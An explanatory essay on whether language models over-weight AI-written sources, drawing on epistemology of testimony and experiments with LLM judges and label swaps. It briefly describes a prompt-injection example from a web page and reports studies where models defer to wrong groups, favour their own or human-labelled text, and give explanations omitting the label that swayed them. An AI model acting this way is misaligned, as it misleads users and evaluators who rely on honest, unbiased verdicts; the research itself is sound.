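# Do AI systems over-trust AI-generated sources, and is that an appeal to authority?

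## What a source is to a language model, and what it means to give one weight

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about medicine, law and the news, and their answers are often based on web pages, research papers and messages from other AI systems. When those texts disagree, the model's answer follows one, combines them or reports the disagreement. Some researchers worry that models may rely too heavily on AI-generated text, including text they wrote themselves.

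Suppose a user asks a medical assistant whether to take a certain antibiotic with food. The software around the model supplies a medical journal article that recommends an empty stomach and a reply from another company's chatbot that recommends a meal. The user wants one answer, so the model must choose. Most doctors would side with the journal because reviewers read the article before it appeared, its authors put their names to it, and the journal can print a correction. The model, however, receives only one long string of text, in which a source appears as a title, a name, a way of phrasing things, or a marker that shows whose turn in the conversation a passage belongs to.

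### Where sources reach a model

A language model first encounters sources in its training data, the large collection of text from which it learns to predict tokens. That collection includes journal articles, forum posts, advertising and now a good deal of machine-written text. Training does not record which page supplied which fact. The model does learn sources' reputations, however, because people write about medical journals and chatbots in different tones, and those associations can affect its output when a question mentions either one.

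Training also yields a measure of how surprising any text is to the model, its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, take the probability p that the model gave to each token in light of the tokens before it, and compute:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

A model that gives every token of a sentence a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that sentence, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to that model, and another model may have a different perplexity on the same text. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so "take it with a meal" could have a lower perplexity than "take it an hour before eating" just because people write it more often.

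Models that rely only on their training often fabricate facts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) describes the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches for documents relevant to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The search therefore determines which sources the model sees, and the model then selects which of those to use. The documents can conflict because one is out of date, two people or places share a name, or somebody published a falsehood.

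How much a model can consider sources depends partly on its instructions. In a test prompt from *ConflictScore* (2026), the model receives a set of web documents with a warning of contradictions among them, and must give the most reliable answer, A or B. A follow-up prompt for revising an answer lists the quality, recency and credibility of the sources as things to consider. One prompt in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions on which published studies disagree, ruled out "quality rankings". A clarified wording still barred journal rankings but let the model compare study designs and limitations reported in the abstracts. Under that wording, the model could favour the antibiotic article because it describes a randomised trial, but not because of its journal.

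Other AI systems supply a growing share of what models read. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine, and it can delegate parts of the task to other agents. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, classifies the work that a subordinate copy of Claude returns to the copy in charge as a "conversational input". Search results and documents shared by a user belong to the same class. The chatbot's advice about the antibiotic could reach a model this way, in a report from another agent.

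A model also reads its own earlier text. In a typical chat product, the software sends the conversation so far back to the model at every turn, with the model's past replies labeled as its own. Like other statements about authorship, these labels can be false. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that company's counterpart to the constitution, notes that developers can insert "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated.

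Finally, a model may receive texts to grade. A language model that scores or ranks texts is called an LLM judge. The texts are often the output of other models, and some may be the judge's own. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. They can use the results to decide which of two models looks better or which answers go into the next round of training.

### Measuring source weight

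In all these places, we can measure source weight, which is how much a model's answer or verdict changes when the source of a claim changes but the claim stays the same. This definition concerns only output, so it requires no view on whether a model has beliefs or trusts anybody.

Schuster and colleagues give the idea a formula. They show a model two conflicting pieces of information, A and B, with no source attached, and record the probability that it assigns to answering A. Then they attach a source to each and record the probability again. The source preference is the difference:

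SP = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose that in the antibiotic case the model puts a probability of 0.50 on "empty stomach" when neither text has a name on it, and 0.80 once the journal's name stands over that answer and the chatbot's over the other. The source preference is +0.30. Now swap the names, so that the journal appears to recommend a meal. If the probability of "empty stomach" falls to 0.20, the answer is following the names. If it stays near 0.80, something other than the names' meaning is at work, and the experimenter has to look for it. (All these figures are invented.)

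If a model already gives "empty stomach" a probability of 0.98, a source supporting that answer can add at most 0.02, however much weight the source would carry elsewhere. Schuster and colleagues therefore built conflicts in which a model has no prior reason to favour either side. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, and changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. No pair had a right answer that a model could have learned in training.

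The researchers also controlled for other possible errors in the measurement. They presented the facts in plain tables so that writing style could not favour either side. They showed every pair in both orders because models often favour an option for its position. They invented the sources, from government registries down to social media accounts, so that the reputation of a real newspaper or agency could not affect the result. Because the formula compares two sources, they measured the effect of a single source by pairing it with the statement "No source available".

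They also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. This is a separate measurement from source weight, which refers to what a model does when the two sources disagree about a fact. A model's answer about credibility may not match that behaviour.

Even behaviour can give more than one measure of a source's weight. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) present a model with a proposed answer and change only the line that credits it to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. They record a rating on a seven-point scale and whether the model corrects the answer when it is wrong. A source could raise the rating without affecting whether the model makes the correction. The correction matters more to anyone relying on the antibiotic advice, so a figure for source weight means little unless the reader knows which outcome it describes.

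The line that Satla and Nagaraj vary is a source label, which tells the model, truly or falsely, who produced a text. The label effect is the change in the model's judgement caused by the label alone. For example, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tests five models with a wrong diagnosis, presented either as a misleading cue or as though a specialist had endorsed it. The difference in the models' judgements between these two conditions is the label effect. Comparing the misleading cue with a neutral prompt instead measures the effect of the wrong suggestion itself.

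If a judge prefers poems correctly labeled "human", the label may have swayed the judge, or the poems may simply be better. False labels help separate these two explanations. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge literary style, reverses the labels and defines attribution bias as the difference between how often judges select a text under reversed labels and under true ones. Blind evaluation removes the labels altogether, so the judge sees only the text.

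### Authority to inform and authority to command

The word "authority" has two meanings here, and much of the technical literature uses only one. Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a subject, such as a pharmacology journal has on antibiotics. An appeal to authority supports a claim on the grounds that such a source asserts it, and is a fallacy only when the source does not warrant that support. The other kind of authority is standing to tell a model what to do.

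Engineers have focused mostly on command, for security reasons. Wallace and colleagues, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), compared a language model to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. They proposed ranking instructions by origin, so that the model follows the higher-ranking one when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this rank "instruction privilege" and defines it as an instruction's level of authority over the model's behaviour, based on how much the system or its designer trusts the instruction's source. A common ordering, from highest to lowest, is the system prompt (which holds the operator's standing instructions), the user, the conversation history and the output of tools.

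A web page ranks lowest in that ordering. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which the assistant opens a page and finds a message telling visiting language models to end their response with a "Read more" link to a given address. The assistant should leave the link out. If the page also had dosing advice for the antibiotic, the assistant could use that advice after judging its reliability. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to judge tool results and documents by their reliability, trusting an established programming tool more than a poor website, and to treat any instructions inside them as information rather than as commands. A medical page that contains such an instruction also gives a reader some reason to doubt its dosing advice.

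These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and does not claim that current models meet it. The text has also changed since the version with the "Read more" example. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), and the new version includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). There is less guidance to consult on how far a model should believe a source. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of Claude's constitution, mention advice on weighting search results of differing reliability only as an example of the further guidelines that Anthropic might provide.

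A ranking of who may give orders does not show who is right. A calculator cannot give instructions but is nearly always correct about arithmetic, while a user may direct the whole conversation and be wrong about the antibiotic. A single message can also contain both instructions and information. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) splits each message into an instruction component, the behaviour it calls for, and a data component, the content that the model processes without acting on it. The split depends on context, so an email that is plain data in one situation can amount to a request to share confidential project details in another. This makes it harder to measure how much weight a model gives a source. If an experimenter writes "your developer says the answer is B", a model that switches to B may be deferring to the developer's knowledge or obeying what looks like an order, and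 the probabilities cannot distinguish between the two.

### Three routes to undue weight

A language model could give AI-written text more weight than it deserves because the text is labelled as coming from an AI system. This can be tested by keeping the text fixed and changing the label, as in the experiments on attribution lines and specialists. The label could also make the model trust the text less, so the test has to allow for an effect in either direction.

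Style can affect how much weight a model gives a text even when no label identifies the source. AI systems tend to write fluent, orderly prose, which may be predictable to a model because models learn from overlapping collections of text. In medicine, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for a false claim presented in medical terminology with plausible reasoning, so that the wording itself makes it seem credible. The idea concerns human readers, but such wording might also influence a model. An experiment that changes only the label can't detect an effect of style, because the text stays the same. Detecting one requires two texts with the same content, one by a person and one by an AI system, and an evaluation that doesn't reveal which is which. Matching the content is difficult, and if the AI version of the antibiotic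 advice is also clearer or more complete, a preference for it may be justified.

A model may also give a text more weight because it wrote the text itself. Several causes can overlap here. The conversation may mark the text as the model's own, the style is familiar, and the model would probably give the same answer again. A model that wrongly advised taking the antibiotic with a meal may approve that advice when asked to check it because it repeats the mistake, regardless of who wrote the advice. Self-preference means rating one's own output above what its quality warrants, so a test for it needs an independent standard of quality, such as a known correct answer or the judgment of human experts.

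It also needs to separate real authorship from stated authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a judge sees its own work and another's, with each attributed to the judge in some cases and to the other author in the rest. A statistical model then estimates separate effects for the label, the true author and their combination. The researchers matched the items for quality and used the true-author effect to check the matching, expecting it to be near zero. An effect far from zero could mean that the matching was poor, but it could also mean that the judge prefers its own style.

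In the antibiotic case, the chatbot's reply could gain weight from both its label and its style, and also from its authorship if the chatbot ran on the same model as the assistant. These effects could also conflict. A model might give the reply less weight when it sees the chatbot's name, but still prefer its wording to the journal's when the name is removed.

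## Deciding how much weight a source deserves

In the antibiotic example, adding the names of the journal and the chatbot raised the model's probability of "empty stomach" from 0.50 to 0.80. Whether the model gave the journal too much weight depends on how much more often the journal is right than the chatbot, which those figures don't measure. To judge whether a model over-weights a source, we therefore need a standard for when a source's word is a good reason to accept a claim, and how strong a reason it is.

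### Locke and Walton on the appeal to authority

The appeal to authority got its Latin name from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). Locke lists four ways to prevail in a dispute, and one is to cite people whose learning, rank or power has earned them a reputation. An opponent may then give in to avoid looking arrogant. Locke called this *argumentum ad verecundiam*, an argument to modesty. He objected that a person's reluctance to contradict a learned doctor does not prove the doctor right.

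Locke still accepted testimony as evidence. Earlier in the same work he lists what a listener should consider: the number of witnesses, their honesty and skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, whether the account is consistent, and any testimony against it. He thought a report grows weaker each time it passes from one person to another, and that a claim first made on slight grounds gains nothing from repetition.

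The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), treats the appeal as a reasonable form of argument with known weak points. Its premises are that a source is an expert in some field and asserts a claim within that field, and its conclusion is that the claim is plausible. The argument is defeasible, meaning it supports its conclusion until further information undermines it. Walton supplies six critical questions for finding such information.

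The expertise question is how credible the source is as an expert. If the person who wrote the antibiotic article has no training in pharmacology, the first premise is false and the article deserves no more weight than a layperson's opinion. The field question is whether the claim falls within the expert's subject. A heart surgeon's expertise may not extend to how food affects the absorption of an antibiotic.

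Walton also asks what the expert actually asserted. Suppose the article reports only that food slows absorption a little, and a chatbot summarises this as "the journal says to take it on an empty stomach". That advice is the chatbot's inference, so the journal's reputation doesn't support it. This question matters a great deal with language models because they can attach a real journal's name to a statement the journal never published.

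Trustworthiness concerns the expert's honesty, care and freedom from bias. An expert who lacks any of these may know the right answer and still misreport it. Consistency is whether other experts agree. If they don't, someone can make an equally good appeal to authority for the opposite conclusion, and the listener has to compare the experts. Backup evidence is support for the expert's assertion, such as a trial or a laboratory measurement. Without it, the listener has only the expert's guess.

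These questions identify ways the argument can fail, but in many real cases the answer is "partly". The surgeon, for example, knows more about antibiotics than most patients do. We need probabilities to work out how much weight remains when the argument only partly fails.

### Turning reliability into odds

Suppose the journal answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct. It will say "yes" with probability 0.9 when "yes" is true and 0.1 when it is false. Dividing the two gives a likelihood ratio of 9, which measures how strongly the journal's "yes" favours "yes". Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

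odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent source

Sources are independent in this sense if, whatever the true answer is, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

Someone with no prior view on whether to take the antibiotic on an empty stomach starts at even odds. The journal's answer is "yes", which raises the odds of "yes" to 9 to 1. The chatbot's answer is "no". Because the chatbot is right 80% of the time, its answer has a likelihood ratio for "yes" of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Multiplying the odds by 1/4 gives 9 to 4, so "yes" has a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

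The names should have moved the model from 0.50 to 0.69, so we can compare its measured source preference with +0.19. A model that moved by +0.30 gave the journal too much weight relative to the chatbot. A model can also give an AI source too much weight without showing any preference for it. If it stayed at 0.50 after seeing both names, it treated the chatbot and the journal as equally reliable, even though the journal is more reliable.

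Now suppose that two more AI models join the chatbot. Each of the three is right 80% of the time, and all say "no". If they err independently, the odds of "yes" are 9 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 to 1, or 9 to 64, which is about a 12% chance. If all three repeat one web page that is right 80% of the time, they count as a single source, so the odds go back to 9 to 4, or about a 69% chance. A reader who sees only the three replies can't tell which calculation applies, and so can't tell whether "yes" or "no" is more likely.

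Real models usually fall between these cases. Developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, so a mistake that many pages copy can reach all of them. Some developers also train one model on the output of another. But developers filter their data differently, use different human feedback and connect their models to different search tools, so each model also makes mistakes of its own.

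A simple formula shows what partial sharing does. Let c be the share of questions on which the three models draw on one origin, and suppose that they err independently on the rest. Then:

odds for "yes" = 9 × [0.2c + 0.008(1 − c)] / [0.8c + 0.512(1 − c)]

If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.008 (0.2 cubed), and the chance that all three are right is 0.512 (0.8 cubed).

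| Questions with a shared origin | Odds for "yes" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| 25% | 0.86 to 1 | 46% |
| 50% | 1.43 to 1 | 59% |
| 100% | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

The journal deserves more weight once the models share an origin on about 31% of questions. Even 10% makes a large difference, because three independent models are all wrong only 0.8% of the time, while three copies of one origin are all wrong 20% of the time. At 10% sharing, the shared origin accounts for nearly three quarters of the cases in which all three are wrong.

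The formula simplifies by treating each question as either fully shared or fully independent. It also assumes that the journal's mistakes are independent of the models', which may be false if the models learned about the drug from that journal or if the journal's authors used one of the models. Still, anyone who counts agreeing models as separate sources needs some evidence that their mistakes are independent.

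### Whether followers add evidence

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman proved a general version of the single-origin result in *Experts* (2001). He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is therefore as reliable as the guru, but a thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru alone does. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four accepted it uncritically from one source.

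Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. The likelihood ratio for their joint agreement is:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true)] / [P(X believes H, if H is false) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

If Y follows X blindly, both terms for Y equal 1, and the ratio is the same as for X alone. Y still adds nothing if Y repeats X's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts as extra evidence only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

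Goldman described two ways to meet that condition. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and accept the claim after answering them. An AI system could therefore add evidence by rerunning the analysis in the antibiotic article, even though it learned of the claim there, but not by merely rewording the abstract.

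Agreement among a large group can therefore be worth less than agreement among a smaller one. Goldman's example was that creationists would not deserve more credence than evolutionary scientists even if they outnumbered them, assuming that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a listener who knows of no connection between two experts may assume by default that there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He was writing about people, but his objection applies at least as strongly to models trained on the same text.

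In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that it is often a bad idea to choose a view by counting the experts who hold it, but he argues that their agreement can sometimes add evidence even when it is not independent. He thinks Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples of the guru and the rumour unconvincing.

One reason to take the reply seriously is that followers usually choose whom to follow, and that choice can be evidence for a claim even if they never checked it. Suppose a guru is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 50% of the time. If a claim starts at even odds, the guru's word makes it 70% likely. Suppose also that a good guru has a 60% chance of winning over a given listener and a poor one has a 30% chance. Learning that the listener became a follower then raises the chance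 that the guru is good from 50% to about 67%, and the chance that the claim is true from 70% to about 77%.

In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on someone else's word can still use their own judgment, by considering whether the speaker is reliable and watching for reasons to doubt what they hear. In her view, their agreement can count even if they have no separate evidence for the claim, because it shows that the claim passed those checks.

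These positions are closer than they look. Goldman's condition already gives credit to a person who screens claims, and he separately counts other people's assessments of an expert as evidence. The remaining dispute is whether a follower's agreement should count when a listener doesn't know how the follower came to agree. When the follower is an AI system, how it came to agree can often be investigated. An agent that copies a web page after a search has chosen a source, and if its search tool favours reliable pages, the copying is some evidence that the page is reliable. Three agents with the same search tool largely repeat a single choice, so the second and third add much less evidence.

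Zach Barnett proposes judging agreement by whether a listener should have expected, in advance, that the thinkers would reach the same conclusion. This doesn't require tracing where each belief came from. If their agreement was certain beforehand, it counts only as much as one of their opinions. Three runs of a model that always gives the same answer to a question therefore count as one run. Developers can estimate how predictable agreement between different models is by asking them many questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. Finding out whether the models themselves discount repeated claims requires separate experiments.

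### Estimating how reliable a source is

The calculation also requires an accuracy figure for each source, and the 90% and 80% above are invented. Goldman mainly asked how a novice could judge accuracy when two experts disagree and the novice can't assess the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

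Arguments can help a novice compare experts even if the novice doesn't understand every premise. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman was warier of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply. A fluent reply might show that an expert has considered the objection before, but well-coached witnesses are fluent too. Language models produce polished prose on almost any topic, whether or not the content is right, so polish is an even poorer guide to their expertise.

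A source also needs to have been in a position to know. Goldman gives the example of someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the stranger until they open their eyes and see that the stranger is blindfolded. A chatbot without a search tool is much like that stranger when it describes events after its training.

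As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a favourable report carries less information when it comes from a group that almost never publishes an unfavourable one. An AI model asked to evaluate its own developer's products would raise the same concern.

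Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an expert's answers at first, but Goldman pointed out that some hard questions become easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown real knowledge to people who couldn't have made them. Researchers can test AI models in the same way, with questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

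A source's average accuracy can mislead when sources disagree. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and a model gets all of those right and 60% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. But if disagreements arise only on the hard questions, its likelihood ratio in a dispute is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The same correction applies to the journal, so a fair comparison uses each source's accuracy on the kind of question in dispute.

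Unlike Goldman's novice, a language model can often produce its own answer. It could then judge a source by how often the source agrees with it, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. This is risky when the source is another model with similar training. If both models wrongly recommend taking the antibiotic with a meal, each would count the other as correct and the journal as mistaken. Their shared errors would then improve their track records when they should have lowered them.

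### What the developers ask of their models

In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Locke likewise thought respect for a reputation was no substitute for proof.

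Claude can use the odds to work out how good a reason it needs to overrule a source. Suppose an official body is right 90% of the time on a topic and Claude's unaided answer is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the body still has a 69% chance of being right when they disagree. To side with itself, Claude would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9/4 in favour of its own answer. A model that trusted its own first answer because it was allowed to disagree would be giving too much weight to an AI source, itself.

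Anthropic comes closest to a general standard in a passage about people's trust in AI. It writes that this trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable enough and the trust is sensitive to that reliability, as when a reader relies on an encyclopedia they have good reason to expect to be accurate. The test also works for Claude's own trust in a journal or a chatbot. Anthropic's advice on programming tools and poor websites applies it to particular sources.

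OpenAI's published rules deal more with instructions, and a source's place in a ranking of who may give orders doesn't provide the 90% or 80% that the calculation needs. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an analysis by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the first version of the Spec called files, quotations and tool outputs "untrusted data" by default. That label is also about whether to follow instructions, so it applies to a page from a medical journal no matter how accurate the page is.

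Other parts of the Spec concern accuracy. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes. Newsroom America reports that honesty in the October 2026 revision includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. That helps a model work out why a user is asking about the antibiotic, which is a different task from deciding whether the journal or the chatbot is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

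These rules cover the reliability of sources more than their independence. Anthropic recognises that Claude's errors can recur across many conversations, and gives this as one reason Claude should be cautious about taking drastic action on its own initiative. Repeated errors also matter when one copy of Claude delegates a question to others and has to judge their reports. Suppose three copies read the same web page and all report that the antibiotic should be taken with a meal, against the journal's advice. With the accuracies used above, a copy that counted them as three independent witnesses would give the journal a 12% chance of being right, when it should count them as one source and give the journal about a 69% chance.

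## Testing labels: the same claim from a person, an expert or an AI

If a model gives the chatbot's antibiotic advice extra weight because it comes from a chatbot, the model's answer should change when the same advice is attributed to a doctor. Researchers have tested this with yes-or-no questions, short stories, news comments and predictions about patients. Models usually gave an answer or text less weight when it was labeled as coming from an AI, most clearly when the alternative label was a human expert. In some experiments, they gave it more weight.

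### How a label swap works

Swapping two labels, such as "human" and "AI", can reveal a label effect but doesn't show whether the human label helped the text or the AI label hurt it. A blind condition, in which the text has no label, provides a baseline. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used one to measure how much models agreed with statements on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. In some comparisons, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed more with a statement when the prompt named no source.

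Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use blind, true and flipped labels, a placebo label, and a condition that reveals the source after the verdict. The placebo label adds words but no useful information about the author, so it shows how much verdicts change just because the prompt is different. A source revealed after the verdict can't have influenced it, but could influence an explanation written later.

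The wording also needs care, because a label like "By Raymond Queneau" indicates that the author is famous as well as human, while "Human-authored" indicates only that the author is human. Labels for machines vary in the same way. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that models tested in 2024 gave an "expert algorithm" higher trust ratings than a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" lower ones.

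Finally, the experimenter has to choose what to record. A forced choice resembles many real uses of a model, but it can miss large changes. A model whose probability of answering "yes" drops from 98% to 60% still answers "yes". The probabilities of the answer tokens would reveal the drop, but many companies don't release them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) could obtain them for only one of their four models.

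### Following a group that is wrong

Bajaj and Tiganj told models how others had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Central Bank of India is a nationalised bank. For the bank question, they gave the models a short passage on the subject, said that nine domain experts had all answered no, and asked for a one-word answer. In other versions the nine were friends or other LLMs, and some groups had one, three or five members. The prompt gave each group's label, size and answer, but never its reasons.

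The researchers tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They took 300 questions from each of three collections: BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension; StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning; and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. Each group had a 50% chance of being right, whatever its label.

On a question with two possible answers, a model that answers wrongly will match a wrong group whether or not the group influenced it. The rates below therefore need to be compared with how often the models were wrong when the prompt mentioned no group.

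| Collection | Wrong with no group (range across models) | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Attributing a wrong answer to nine LLMs raised the error rate on BoolQ by about five percentage points, while attributing it to nine experts raised it by about 25. The effect of nine friends was within two points of the effect of nine LLMs on every dataset. Since friends are also human, the word "expert" explains the larger effect, rather than the source being human.

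These figures show how much weight the models gave each source, but not whether it was too much. The experts were right only half the time, but a model given one question at a time can't discover that. A person told that nine specialists disagree with them has good reason to reconsider.

On BoolQ questions where the group was wrong, nine experts shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) towards the group's answer by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine LLMs and 2.31 for nine friends. A shift of 7.97 multiplies the odds by about 2,900, and one of 3.70 multiplies them by about 40. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time should multiply the odds by 9 × 9, or 81. Nine unanimous LLMs therefore influenced Llama less than two such sources should. Nine experts influenced it more than three such sources should, but less than four.

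### When a human and an LLM disagree

In another experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj paired one human with one LLM and gave them opposite answers. They then looked at the questions on which a model changed the answer it had given without advice. When the human was an expert, the changed answers matched the expert's 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS.

A friend did much worse against the LLM. When models changed their answers, they moved to the friend's side 40% of the time on BoolQ, 38% on StrategyQA and 28% on ETHICS, and to the LLM's side the rest of the time. Models seldom changed their answers, so the BoolQ figure is based on about 98 changes among 2,400 responses. The preference for the LLM was clearest on moral questions, where there were more than twice as many changes.

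Llama's probabilities show the same pattern. The log-odds moved 2.48 away from the friend's answer when the friend was right, and 0.09 towards it when the friend was wrong. Some of the larger shift probably comes from doubt, because any disagreement can make a model less sure of an answer it had right. If doubt is equally strong in both cases, averaging the shifts towards the LLM's answer (2.48 and −0.09) cancels it and leaves about 1.2, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 3.3. The published sample prompt mentions the LLM last, so the order may account for part of this shift.

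Preferring an LLM to a friend may be reasonable on factual questions. The four models answered nearly 90% of BoolQ correctly without help, and the prompt includes no information about whether the friend knows anything about banks. The preference is harder to defend on ETHICS, where some models did much worse and the correct answers are moral judgements.

### Choosing between two complete texts

When an answer comes without reasons, a model has little to judge it by except its source. A judge who can read the full text should need the label less. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested this in *The human-authorship halo*, first posted in October 2025 and revised in September 2026. They took 30 passages from Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose the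 version that better matched the named style.

The models chose the AI text 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% under true labels and 64.1% under reversed labels, which credited GPT-4's version to a human and Queneau's to an AI. People chose it 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% under true labels and 61.5% under reversed labels. Reversing the labels raised the AI text's share by 34.3 points among the models and 13.7 points among people. All 13 models favoured the human label, each more strongly than people did on average.

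The models shifted by similar amounts when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the choice was between "an award-winning AI" and "a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result. When 14 models judged texts written by all 14, reversing the labels still moved their choices by 25.8 points, so GPT-4's style doesn't explain it either.

One exercise required a text without the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. The published English version obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 64% of runs when it was labelled as human and 29% when it was labelled as AI. People chose it 18% of the time under the human label and 39% under the AI label. Each percentage comes from only 30 to 40 responses, but people seem to have checked the rule, while many models seem to have accepted the mistakes because of the human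 label. Language models are often poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so they may have relied more on the label.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached source labels to pairs of texts that people had written, so the label "LLM" was always false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers gave the two texts in each pair different labels, swapped them, and measured the change in how often the judge picked the first text. The judges favored texts labeled as human over texts labeled "LLM", and favored both over texts labeled "unknown source".

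Swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" moved GPT-4o's choices by 4 points on the answers and 16 on the stories, and Gemini's by 6 and 22. With 100 pairs, a change of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts, so the smaller results are weak evidence. The researchers ranked "expert" first, but they tested that label only with GPT-4o on the answers, and only against "unknown". It moved the choices by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human" against "unknown".

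Swapping the dates "2025" and "1950" shifted GPT-4o's choice of answers by 30 points, more than any of these labels did. A judge that favours human labels may therefore be responding to many kinds of background detail, including authorship.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people and LLM judges also gave higher trust ratings to content labelled as human. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that a label alone is enough to shift an LLM judge's scores when it marks a text as the judge's own or another model's.

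### Explanations that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges for a short reason with each verdict. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned the text's supposed author or date, even in experiments where swapping those labels had changed many verdicts.

Some explanations would be expected to leave out the label, because most verdicts would have been the same under either label and the instructions for the question-and-answer pairs told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. The judge also gave its choice before its reason, so the reason may be an after-the-fact justification. Still, the label did affect some verdicts, and readers can't tell which ones from the explanations.

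*The human-authorship halo* shows that a model's stated reasons can reverse when the labels change. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one model had judged the same two texts, once under true labels and once under reversed labels. The model switched its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. In 96% of those switches, at least one criterion that had favoured one text now favoured the other. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science-fiction version under the true label and called them excessive under the false one.

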